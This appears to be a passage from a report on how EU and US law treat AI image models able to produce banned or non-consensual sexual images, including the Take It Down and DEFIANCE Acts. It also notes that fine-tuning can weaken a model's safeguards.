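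It is uncertain how the ban will affect a general image model that becomes less safe through harmless fine-tuning, and the answer will depend largely on how regulators treat systems that can produce banned images but weren't built to do so, and on which safeguards they consider sufficient. There will be no enforcement decisions to learn from until the ban applies. However, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, has already referred the matter to the European Commission and two French bodies following the AI Forensics study, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

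In the United States, Hawkins and colleagues found no federal ban on creating such images in early 2025. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, another bill against non-consensual deepfakes, as Biometric Update reports in *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. The Take It Down Act doesn't require developers to test whether a model's safety survives fine-tuning.
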